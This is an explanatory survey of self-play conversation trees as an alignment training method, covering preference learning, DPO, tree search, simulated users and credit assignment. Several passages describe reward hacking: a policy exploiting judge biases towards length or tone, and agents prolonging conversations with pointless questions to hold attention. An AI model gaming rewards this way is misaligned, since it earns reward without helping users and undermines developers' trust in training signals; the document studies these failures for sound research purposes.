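# Self-play conversation trees as a source of alignment training signal

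## Training a model on conversations it holds with itself

Self-play trains a model on exchanges in which copies or versions of it take different roles. For a language model, the exchange is a conversation. One copy may write as a user while another answers, or one may propose an answer while another attacks it. If the conversation splits at some turn, so that two or more replies to the same opening each get their own continuation, it becomes a conversation tree. A judge can compare the branches to indicate which replies the model should produce more often. Researchers use these comparisons to train for qualities that are hard to write down as a rule, such as tact or honesty, which makes the method part of alignment, the attempt to get AI systems to behave as people intend.

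The idea comes from board games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Given only the rules, it started with random moves. Before each move, it simulated many continuations by searching a tree of possible games. The rules determined the score of each finished game: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then adjusted a neural network to bring its predicted outcomes closer to these scores and its move probabilities closer to those from the search. After four hours of training, AlphaZero outperformed Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion.

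When a program learns a board game by playing against itself, the rules determine who won, however weak or odd the play. No comparable rule determines whether two copies of a model have discussed a moral dilemma well. The training signal must instead come from a judge who scores the transcript, a written principle against which a model checks a reply, or an opponent with an incentive to expose errors. Any of these can be mistaken, and a model in training will adapt to incorrect verdicts as readily as to correct ones.

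Some tasks avoid this difficulty because a program can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, surveyed studies of self-play in language models and found them concentrated in such checkable domains. *GameSmith* (2026) stays with games and uses a language model to invent new two-player ones inside templates whose scoring code is fixed. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, rose from an average of 45.5 to 62.5 on 13 benchmarks after learning from a larger model's games, and to 64.9 after reinforcement learning on its own, so most of the gain came from the larger model. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) converts open-ended tasks into a version of the party game "Who is the spy", in which players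 hold unequal information and the rules decide the winner. The designers intend that only a player good at the underlying task can win, but the rules cannot guarantee this. Most work on open conversation uses a fallible judge instead.

### Human preferences and their partial replacement

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. In reinforcement learning, a policy is anything that maps a situation to probabilities over actions. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes the situation as the prompt and the tokens written so far, and the action as the next token. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole reply, so the policy can also be seen as a distribution over replies, which training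 shifts.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text as a web page might, which often doesn't help someone with a question. The standard remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied it with a team of 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers, which the model learned to imitate. They then ranked alternative outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues noted that they had aligned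 the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to human values in general.

Even in RLHF, then, the reward during training comes from a model that learned from examples supplied by people. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced some of those people as well. It had a model choose which of two replies to a harmful prompt better satisfied a written principle, then trained the reward model on those choices. This method, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), kept human labels for helpfulness. Cost and speed were part of the motive, since changing the objective no longer required a new round of labelling. Another motive was to make the objective easier to understand, because people can read a list of about ten principles but can't tell what tens of thousands of labels add up to. The human labels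 were also flawed, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to objectionable requests, and the earlier assistant could get stuck giving such replies for the rest of a conversation.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that a single human preference now costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and a model's judgement less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, whereas AI data has little noise but a good deal of bias. Srivastava and Aggarwal explain why this matters. If human errors are random and average out to zero, the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. If a model judge favours long answers, that bias is present in every label, and collecting more labels only reinforces it.

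The rule probably understates human bias. A crowd that favours evasive answers also errs in one direction, and more labels from the same crowd would not correct this. But model judges are biased too. Yu and colleagues tested nine of them on 150 comparisons chosen to expose bias towards length, formatting or tone. Average accuracy ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5. With an explicit rubric, a list of criteria for the case at hand, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.84. Reward hacking occurs when a policy learns to exploit errors like these and earns more reward without doing the task better.

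### From a comparison to an update

The basic unit of this kind of training is the preference pair: two replies to the same prefix, one marked better than the other. To learn from pairs one needs an assumption about how the marks relate to quality. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

$y_1$ and $y_2$ are two replies to the same prefix $x$. The reward $r(x,y)$ measures how good a reply $y$ is after that prefix, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two replies. The left-hand side is the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two equally good replies are each preferred half the time. A reply with a reward one point higher is preferred 73 percent of the time, and one with a reward two points higher 88 percent. The probability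 depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

RLHF fits $r$ to the recorded choices and then maximises it, with a penalty on the policy for drifting away from a fixed starting model, the reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the separate reward model. The penalised problem has an exact solution, and rearranging it expresses the reward in terms of the best policy $\pi^*$:

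$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible reply, which is too expensive to estimate in practice. But it depends on the prefix alone. Subtract the rewards of two replies to the same prefix, as Bradley-Terry requires, and it disappears. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

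$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

$D$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. In each pair, $y_w$ is the winning reply and $y_l$ is the losing one. $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. The fraction inside $g(y)$ measures how much more probable the reply $y$ has become since training began. A larger constant $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference.

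At the start of training, the two policies are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on any pair is 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.626. The gradient gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

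The cancellation works only when both replies follow the same prefix, as they do wherever a conversation tree splits. The loss also doesn't depend on why $y_w$ won, so if the judge picked it for its length, training still makes that longer reply more probable.

### A small tree and the four steps

People wrote conversation trees before models did. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in which more than 13,000 volunteers wrote both sides of conversations with an imagined assistant and ranked alternative replies to the same message. The released dataset has 66,497 trees, but only 10,968 are complete, and most of the others consist of a single opening prompt. Self-play uses the same tree structure, with models writing the messages. The scores in the small example below are invented.

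```
PREFIX: a user asks whether to pay off a loan early
|
+-- REPLY A: recommends paying it off at once
|   |
|   +-- A1: the user thanks the assistant and leaves    score 9
|   +-- A2: the user mentions an early-repayment fee    score 1
|
+-- REPLY B: asks about the interest rate and any fees
    |
    +-- B1: the user knows both and gets a worked sum   score 9
    +-- B2: the user learns where to look them up       score 7
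```

Each turn is a node and each continuation a branch. The prefix is everything before the split, which is one message here but could be twenty. A and B are sibling replies, which the policy sampled for the same turn. A1, A2, B1 and B2 are rollouts, conversations simulated onward to see where a reply leads. A judge who saw only the two replies might well choose A, which answers the question. But B scores higher in the rollouts, with an average of 8 against 5 for A, only because one simulated user happened to mention the fee. Based on A1 alone, A would lead by 9 to 8. The fault in A would stay hidden if no simulated user mentioned the fee.

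Training a model on such trees takes four steps. *Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact example, in which a model learns motivational interviewing, a counselling technique for helping people change a habit.

1. Branch. At each of its turns the counsellor model samples several replies. A simulated patient then continues the conversation from each of them, for five further steps in the deeper version.
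2. Score. A judge grades every branch, using questionnaires about the session and about the working relationship between counsellor and patient.
3. Convert. The replies with the highest and lowest scores become a preference pair, provided that the gap is at least 0.1. Other systems skip the pairing and use the score itself as a reward.
4. Train. DPO updates the counsellor model on the pairs, and the new version grows the next set of trees. Baruch and colleagues ran seven such rounds.

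The system is self-play only in a loose sense, because a different model, GPT-3.5, played the patient. GPT-3.5 was also the judge, both during training and in the final evaluation. A higher final score therefore shows that the counsellor got better at producing responses that GPT-3.5 rates highly, which may or may not be what a patient needs.

### Search, critique and debate

Methods differ mainly in how they grow the tree and what they use in place of the rules of a game. Search over conversations is closest to AlphaZero. The system simulates how the conversation might continue after each of several candidate replies, has a judge score the results, and then either runs more simulations from the promising replies or continues from the best one.

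A critique chain replaces the rules with a written principle. The model answers, criticises its answer against the principle and writes a revision, which becomes a training example. Constitutional AI established this pattern in 2022.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two agents by self-play to argue before a human judge, where one side's win is the other's loss. They pointed out that AlphaZero already fits this description: a move is a claim, the countermove is a rebuttal, and the rules of Go serve as the judge, with a final score that even a novice can count. A single debate is one path through the tree of all possible arguments, and strong opponents are supposed to make that path informative about the rest. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but Irving and colleagues regard whether this holds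 in any given setting as an empirical question. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used debate to label rewards, with a critic examining a proposer's answer before a weaker judge decides whether it is correct.

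## How a conversation is branched and searched

The tree about the loan had two replies and four endings, but realistic trees are far larger. If an assistant has four candidate replies at each of ten turns, and the user gives a single answer to each, the tree has $4^{10}$ endings, or just over a million. In general, $b$ replies at each of $d$ turns produce $b^d$ endings. Nobody can simulate and judge them all, so a method's designer has to decide where to split the conversation, how many sibling replies to sample there, how far to simulate each one, who plays the other speaker and which branches to continue.

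Savage (2025) grew complete trees in *Conversation Forests* but had to stop at two turns. A model playing a doctor asked a simulated patient four alternative first questions, then four alternative second questions after each answer, for a total of 20 questions and 16 endings. GPT-4o named a diagnosis from each finished transcript, and a second copy checked it against the known diagnosis. Savage also trained the same model on ten separate two-question conversations per case, which also total 20 questions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.2 percent after training on trees, 45.4 percent after training on separate conversations and 45.1 percent with neither. Ministral-8B scored 48.8, 36.2 and 45.5 percent, so most of the gap between its two training methods came from the separate conversations making the model worse. Some of the gain from trees may come from extra grades, since they supplied 16 graded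 endings per case and the separate conversations supplied ten.

Still, there is good reason to expect the tree itself to help. When two conversations differ from the first message onwards, it is hard to tell which turn made one of them better. Sibling replies share everything before the split, so, as *RTPO* (2026) points out, a difference in their results can come only from the reply itself or from chance in the simulation that follows.

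### Preference Tree Optimization

The counselling system by Baruch and colleagues, used earlier to illustrate the four steps, avoids exponential growth of the tree by continuing only the best reply. At each turn the counsellor model samples $N$ replies, and a simulation extends each by $K$ messages. With $K = 5$, the patient writes three messages and the counsellor two. The judge then answers five questions about satisfaction with the session and 17 about the working relationship, and the score is the mean of the two averages. The best and worst replies form a preference pair. The system then adds the best reply to the conversation, the patient model answers it, and the process repeats.

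The search uses the simulated future only to score the reply. Once it selects a reply, the patient model generates a new response to it, which may be less favourable than the simulated response that led to the high score.

Each counsellor turn takes $N(K+1)+1$ messages, where $N$ is the number of replies considered and $K$ is the number of look-ahead messages for each reply. With $N=4$ and $K=5$, a conversation with ten counsellor turns takes 250 messages and one with twenty takes 500. Over the same increase in length, the complete tree would grow from about a million endings to about a trillion.

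Baruch and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B, a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. GPT-3.5 played 96 patients who differed in gender, age, problem (smoking or obesity), how long the problem had lasted, earlier attempts to deal with it and willingness to cooperate. The untrained counsellor scored 3.453. The table gives the average final score after each round of training, with no look-ahead and with five look-ahead messages.

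| Iteration | No look-ahead | Look-ahead of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.657 | 3.710 |
| 2 | 3.593 | 3.794 |
| 3 | 3.682 | 3.866 |
| 4 | 3.777 | 3.793 |
| 5 | 3.611 | 3.942 |
| 6 | 3.644 | 3.884 |
| 7 | 3.565 | 3.982 |

Without look-ahead, the score peaks at 3.777 in the fourth iteration and falls to 3.565 by the seventh. With look-ahead, it rises unevenly to 3.982. One possible explanation is that the reply with the best immediate score often leads to a worse conversation, and that repeated training on such replies does harm. But scores varied considerably between conversations, so each average is uncertain by nearly 0.1, and the fall may be partly due to chance. Baruch and colleagues compared the best model trained with look-ahead to the best trained without it. The difference in final score was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but the difference on the working-relationship questionnaire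 was (p = 0.03). The score gap at the seventh iteration is 0.417, about twice the gap between the two best models, but they report no significance test for it.

The two columns also differ in how many messages they use, since a look-ahead of five takes six messages per candidate reply instead of one. The experiment therefore can't show whether look-ahead is a better use of those messages than sampling more replies or running more conversations.

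Both models are several generations behind current ones. Using GPT-3.5 as patient, labeller and examiner is a more serious weakness, because its scores had correlated only moderately with human assessments. Some of the questions are also odd. One gives the counsellor points if it "took charge of the conversation", though motivational interviewing is supposed to centre on the client.

### Which branches to continue

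Continuing from the winner also gives the model little practice in recovering from its own poor replies, because every later prefix consists of replies that beat their siblings. Picking a sibling at random produces prefixes closer to those the model will encounter in use.

Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, do this. Their system samples $W$ replies, scores each partly on what happens over the next few turns, and then continues from one of them at random. The look-ahead is itself a small tree, with $w$ branches per turn, where $w$ is much smaller than $W$. Its depth $l_i$ shrinks as the conversation proceeds:

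$$l_i = \text{round}\big(\gamma \ln(L - i + 1)\big)$$

$L$ is the maximum number of turns, $i$ is the current turn and $\gamma$ is a constant. If $\gamma$ is 1 and $L$ is 20, the system looks three turns ahead from the first turn, two from the tenth and none from the last. Peng and colleagues argue that early replies determine which topics come up, whereas later ones mostly continue an existing topic. Without look-ahead, the amount of computation would grow in proportion to $WL$. With look-ahead, it grows at most as $W L^{1+\gamma \ln w}$. For $w = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, doubling the length of the conversation multiplies this bound by about 3.2, which is more than for a single path but far below exponential growth.

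Another option is to split only where the choice of reply seems to matter. *ATPO* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how well a conversation will end. At each turn the system samples $N$ replies and computes both the gap between the critic's estimate for the turn and its average estimate after the replies, and the variance among the replies' estimates. Four replies with estimates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 have a variance of 0.16, while four replies at 0.5 have a variance of 0. If a weighted sum of the gap and the variance, after scaling, exceeds a threshold, all $N$ branches continue. Otherwise, the system still keeps all of them a tenth of the time and keeps one at random the rest of the time. Splitting stops once the tree reaches a set number of branches, and each branch then runs to its end. Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way to question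 a simulated patient before answering a medical question, and it scored 0.92 percentage points higher than the much larger GPT-4o.

*AT²PO* (2026) uses a simpler measure of uncertainty, the entropy of the policy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many different continuations. This measure can disagree with the critic's estimates, because entropy may be high for a greeting whose phrasing doesn't affect the outcome and low for a reply that ruins the conversation. The critic's estimates are more closely tied to the outcome, provided they are accurate. If the critic wrongly rates all the replies alike, the system will usually skip the split that would have exposed the error.

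*Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) instead directs compute to branches that are already doing well. Every few steps, a scorer rates the unfinished branches. The best ones split into several, the middling ones continue, and the weakest stop. This avoids using compute to finish unpromising conversations, but it could also cut off a reply whose benefit comes late, such as a question whose answer becomes useful only three turns later.

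Branching partway through a conversation saves compute because the branches share their prefix. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates that a branch from a random point takes, on average, about half the compute of a full conversation. $M$ conversations with $N$ extra branches each then take about as much compute as $M(1 + N/2)$ full ones and yield $M(N+1)$ endings. For example, four conversations with two extra branches each take about as much compute as eight full ones and yield twelve endings.

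Those twelve endings have more in common than twelve independent conversations would. *TreeAdv* (2026) measured this trade-off on single questions, dividing 16 rollouts per question among one, two or four trees. A model that already followed instructions learned best from one tree, while a base model learned best from four and stopped improving early with one. So the right number of branches depends on how varied the model's answers are to begin with, and splitting gains almost nothing if sibling replies are nearly identical.

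Choosing how many turns to simulate involves a similar trade-off. A longer simulation captures more of a reply's consequences, but also more unrelated accidents. A conversation can fail after a good reply because of a blunder several turns later. Preference Tree Optimization simulates one future per reply, so a single odd message from the patient can change which reply is preferred. *CollabLLM* (2025) defines a reply's reward as an average over the conversations that might follow it, estimated by sampling. Averaging reduces the effect of such accidents but multiplies the computation again.

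### Monte Carlo tree search

All the methods so far fix the number of simulations per reply in advance or set it by a threshold. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the family of methods behind AlphaZero, allocates simulations as results come in. It runs many short rounds, each with four phases.

1. Selection. Starting from the current conversation, the program moves down the tree, choosing one reply at each node by the rule below, until it reaches a reply that it has not tried.
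2. Expansion. It simulates one turn with that reply and adds the resulting conversation to the tree as a new node.
3. Simulation. From the new node it continues the conversation to a fixed depth, usually with randomly chosen replies, and adds up the reward.
4. Update. It averages the result into the value of every reply on the path and adds one to their visit counts.

The selection rule picks the reply $a$ with the highest value of

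$$Q(s,a) + \lambda \sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $s$ is the conversation so far, $Q(s,a)$ is the average reward after choosing reply $a$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to $s$, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the program has chosen $a$ there. The first term favours replies that have done well. The second favours replies with few trials, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much that counts.

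Suppose that after ten visits reply A has an average of 0.6 from seven trials and reply B has 0.5 from three. With $\lambda = 0.5$, A's total is 0.89 and B's is 0.94, so the program tries B, although A has the better average. If that trial earns a reward of only 0.2, B's average drops to 0.425 and its total to 0.81. A's total is still 0.89, so the program tries A next. Poor replies therefore get a few trials each, and most trials go to the most promising ones. The total computation is the number of rounds multiplied by the depth of a simulation, whatever the size of the full tree.

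*Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) applied this to persuasion without training any model. Its system, GDP-Zero, tried to persuade someone to donate to the charity Save the Children. During the search, ChatGPT proposed the next move, wrote the persuader's words and played the other person. It also estimated the chance of success by answering ten times, in that person's role, whether they would like to donate.

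Each branch in GDP-Zero is a type of move, such as an emotional appeal, and the system considered seven types. A node stores the sequence of moves but no fixed wording, because a simulated person's answer is uncertain, unlike the position after a chess move. If the program stored an improbable answer in the tree, every simulation below it would start from a conversation that would hardly ever happen. GDP-Zero therefore generates up to three versions of the exchange at each node and samples from them. In tests with parts of the system removed, this feature contributed most to the persuasiveness of the replies.

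With five rounds of search, which took 18 seconds per turn, ChatGPT as judge chose the planned replies over its own unplanned ones 50.65 percent of the time, hardly more than chance. With 50 rounds, which took 740 seconds per turn, it chose them 59.32 percent of the time. Its choices also correlated somewhat with reply length. Yu, Chen and Yu therefore had crowdworkers talk to the systems, with a search of about 35 seconds per turn. Forty people talked to GDP-Zero and 35 to plain ChatGPT, and each group rated the system it used. GDP-Zero scored higher for being convincing (4.38 against 4.10 out of 5) and lower for being manipulative (2.29 against 2.96). The samples are small, but these ratings are better evidence than a model's preference for its own planned replies.

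### Planning without writing the words

Most of those 740 seconds were spent generating text. *Broaden Your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-Turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to search without generating text. Its embedding model turns a text into a list of 4,096 numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list is a point in a space of meanings, so a conversation is a path through that space, and each new message moves it to another point.

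Chen and colleagues built SCOPE, which represents a conversation as a point in semantic space. They trained small networks on a large collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. One network predicts where the assistant's next reply will move the point, and another predicts where the user's answer will move it. A reward model estimates how good each point is. When the assistant has to reply, a language model writes five candidates, SCOPE converts them to points, and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) runs entirely on the small networks. One simulation takes 0.18 seconds, compared with 16.63 seconds when language models write out the conversation. After one second of planning, SCOPE achieved higher rewards than ordinary MCTS did after 70 seconds.

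Chen and colleagues used two rewards: the total length of the user's messages, as a stand-in for engagement, and a low harmfulness score. On openings from a dataset the networks had not trained on, three seconds of planning produced 148 more user tokens over five turns than choosing replies at random. Simulating one turn ahead with a language model produced 37 more. The benefit of searching deeper levelled off at about four turns, probably because small errors in the predicted path add up.

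SCOPE's speed comes with a cruder simulation. Its networks predicted the user's messages less well than the assistant's, which is a weakness in a planner that needs to know how people will react. Chen and colleagues suggest that errors matter little if the best reply still ranks first, and that running many more simulations can make up for some inaccuracy. That argument holds for random errors. The "user" in the tests was another language model, and Llama Guard 2 supplied both the embeddings and the harmfulness score, so the experiments show that SCOPE plans well for that simulated user and that score.

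Neither GDP-Zero nor SCOPE changes the model that writes the replies. Developers can also use search for training, by letting it find good conversations and then training the model to reproduce its choices, as AlphaZero did with moves. *SAPIENT* (Du, Peng and Ning, 2024) does this for a system that recommends items such as restaurants. It keeps the tree small by branching only on whether to ask a question or make a recommendation, and a separate network chooses the question or item. The trained system needs no search when it talks to a customer, so a slow search delays only the developer, though every simulation still costs money.

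### What simulated users get wrong

Every one of these trees depends on who plays the other speaker, which is usually a language model instructed to act as a customer or a patient. These models tend to be more agreeable than real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent, then repeated the tasks with the same agent and 31 simulated users. When GPT-4o played the user, 1 percent of its messages were short and 49 percent were polite, compared with 29 percent and 15 percent of people's messages. Simulated users tended to supply every detail at the start. When things went badly, they were more likely than people to suggest another approach and less likely to complain. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated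 users.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Changing the user model shifted the success rate by up to nine percentage points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a model trained on such conversations may serve those speakers worst.

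One likely cause is that developers train language models to be helpful assistants that keep to the task. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes simulated users who continue until they reach their goal, even when a real person would have left. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reviews evidence that simulated users also flatter, vary little and drift out of character over several turns, and that base models imitate people more faithfully than models with assistant training. *SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable, concluding that simulated users can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in evaluating assistants. But bias matters more in training, which pushes a model towards whatever the simulated user rewards, than in evaluation, which can tolerate a bias that affects all assistants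 equally.

An error in a tree does harm when it favours one reply over its siblings. If the simulated user is equally generous after every reply, all the scores rise together and the ranking stays the same. In the loan example, reply B was better because it asked about fees. A simulated user who volunteers the fee in the first message, as the cooperative ones tend to, removes that advantage. Reply A then looks just as good and saves a turn, and a model that trains on many such trees will ask fewer questions. Adding branches doesn't help, because the same user model answers in all of them.

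Tree search can amplify the simulated user's errors in two ways. When a method continues only from the winning reply, a reply that won because of a simulation error becomes part of the prefix for every later turn. MCTS also concentrates its simulations on the replies that score best, including those the simulated user overrates. GDP-Zero generates several versions of each exchange, which protects against an occasional strange answer but not against a simulated user that is consistently too agreeable.

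Simulated users can be improved, at least in part. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains one on real dialogues and then keeps it fixed while the agent learns. Peng and colleagues did much the same with conversations between players and characters in an online game, and let their simulated user leave. The agent received more reward when the user was less likely to end the conversation, and the user became less patient as training went on. This addresses the customer who never walks away, but it rewards holding someone's attention, which is not the same as helping them. Peng and colleagues warn that agents can prolong a conversation with pointless questions.

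For tasks with definite facts, a narrow simulation may be enough. In Cao and colleagues' system, the simulated patient could answer only from a list of facts about the case, and a check by GPT-4o found invented information in 1.2 percent of its answers. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) narrows the simulation further by replacing the user during search with a program that looks up the answer in a table. A language model plays the user only in the final test, so the planner can't exploit that model's quirks. Preference Tree Optimization lacks this sensible precaution. Neither approach would work for a patient in motivational interviewing, because the exercise is about the patient's reluctance.

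Instructions alone are unlikely to fix the problem. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulated user's prompt based on their findings. Some of the simulated user's habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on an index from 0 to 100. The researchers recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of the tasks to check whether the agents' ranking holds.

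## How scored branches become preference pairs and rewards

A judge can score a whole conversation, but training changes the probability of individual replies. Suppose an assistant writes ten replies and the conversation ends badly. Perhaps the third reply annoyed the user and the other nine were fine, or all ten were mediocre. The final score can be the same in both cases. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which replies deserve the credit or blame.

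One answer is to give all ten replies the final score. This scores some replies wrongly, but good replies turn up more often in good conversations, so the errors average out, though only over a great many conversations. Another answer is to have the judge score each reply as soon as it appears. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) warn against this in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* because, as the loan example showed, a question's value may become clear only after the user answers it.

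Sibling replies allow a more exact answer. Let $Q(x,y)$ be the average final reward when the policy gives reply $y$ after prefix $x$ and then carries on as usual. Simulate one rollout after each of two siblings, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and call the final rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, build their training method on this identity:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_1 - R_2] = Q(x,y_1) - Q(x,y_2)$$

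Because the prefix is shared, the gap between the two final rewards equals, on average, the difference that this one choice makes.

A single comparison can still rank two replies in the wrong order. Suppose $y_1$ is truly better by one point, but random variation in the rest of the conversation gives each final reward a standard deviation of two points. If this variation is normally distributed, one rollout per reply ranks the worse reply first 36 percent of the time. Averaging nine rollouts per reply reduces that to 14 percent.

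### DACT: training a coach and its client together

*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents DACT, a system that teaches a model motivational interviewing. DACT also trains the simulated client, whereas Preference Tree Optimization taught the same skill with a patient model that never changed. The coach and client are two versions of Qwen2.5-32B that first learn to imitate 3,000 conversations written by GPT-4o-mini.

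Each round of training builds three trees. A conversation lasts eight coach turns. At the fourth and sixth turns, the coach samples three replies and the client gives three answers to each, so a tree has $3^4$, or 81, endings. GPT-5.4-mini then judges every coach reply in three steps.

1. It classifies the client's last message as engaged, ambivalent, resistant, emotional or informational.
2. It labels each sentence of the coach's reply with one of 17 functions. Six suit motivational interviewing, such as reflecting what the client said. Three are neutral, and eight are errors, such as unsolicited advice.
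3. It writes out its reasoning and then gives a score from 1 to 5 for each of three qualities: cultivating change talk (the client's own arguments for changing), softening sustain talk (arguments for staying the same) and empathy.

The client's state comes first because the right reply depends on it. A question about reasons for change can score a 5 with an engaged client but only a 1 or 2 with a distressed one.

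These scores cover single replies. To include their consequences, DACT passes later scores back up the tree:

$$Q(n) = r(n) + \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{|C(n)|} \sum_{n' \in C(n)} Q(n')$$

Here $n$ is a node, $r(n)$ is its own score and $C(n)$ is the set of its children, the turns that directly follow it. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later turns count. The calculation starts at the last turn of each branch, where $Q$ equals $r(n)$, and works backwards. Client turns have a score of zero because the aim is to assess the coach. They still count as steps, so a coach turn's score is multiplied by $\gamma$ twice by the time it reaches the previous coach turn.

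Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the coach has two candidate replies, each followed by two possible client answers.

```
REPLY A: score 4
|-- client answer 1 --> next coach reply: score 2
|-- client answer 2 --> next coach reply: score 2

REPLY B: score 3
|-- client answer 1 --> next coach reply: score 5
|-- client answer 2 --> next coach reply: score 4
```

For A, each client answer has a value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so Q(A) = 4 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 5.62. For B, the client answers have values of 4.5 and 3.6, which average 4.05, so Q(B) = 3 + 0.9 × 4.05 = 6.65. B has the higher Q value, although A had the higher immediate score.

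The choice of discount can change which reply is preferred. Long and colleagues used 0.5, which would give A 4.5 and B about 4.13, reversing the preference. The two replies tie when $\gamma$ is about 0.63. At 0.5, each coach turn counts a quarter as much as the one before it, so a reply at the fourth turn gets about three quarters of its total weight from its immediate score. In practice, DACT is therefore much closer to turn-by-turn judging than one would expect from the formula.

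The formula also adds up scores that are always positive, so longer branches tend to get higher values. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a reply that scores 5 and ends the conversation has a value of 5. A mediocre reply that scores 3, followed by four more coach replies that also score 3, has a value of 10.28. Training on such values would teach the coach to prolong conversations. DACT avoids this by running every branch to the eighth coach turn, so siblings have equal rollout budgets. A designer who wants branches to end naturally could average the scores per turn.

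DACT computes a separate $Q$ for each of the three qualities. It keeps a pair of siblings only if one is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one, a relation called Pareto dominance. A reply with values of 4.5, 4.0 and 5.0 beats one with 4.5, 3.5 and 5.0, but forms no pair with one at 4.0, 4.5 and 5.0. Long and colleagues chose this rule because they knew of no clinical basis for weighing one quality against another. It leaves about 50 to 70 of a possible 90 coach pairs per round, so thirteen rounds used fewer than a thousand pairs. The rule sets no minimum gap, so a small difference that arose by chance can produce a pair.

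The client learns from the same trees with the preferences reversed. Among three client answers to the same coach reply, the preferred one leads to worse coaching, again by Pareto dominance. DPO then updates both models. The client's reference policy is always its initial version, which limits how far the client can drift, while the coach's is its previous version.

Long and colleagues tested the coach with 20 client profiles and four simulated clients. They compared it with two versions of GPT-5.5, one with the judge's scoring rubric in its prompt. The table gives averages over the four clients.

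| Coach | Mean score (1 to 5) | Sentences with errors |
|---|---|---|
| DACT | 4.24 | 0.33% |
| GPT-5.5 with the rubric | 3.99 | 12.54% |
| GPT-5.5 with DACT's own prompt | 3.73 | 11.62% |
| The coach before preference training | 2.77 | 25.45% |

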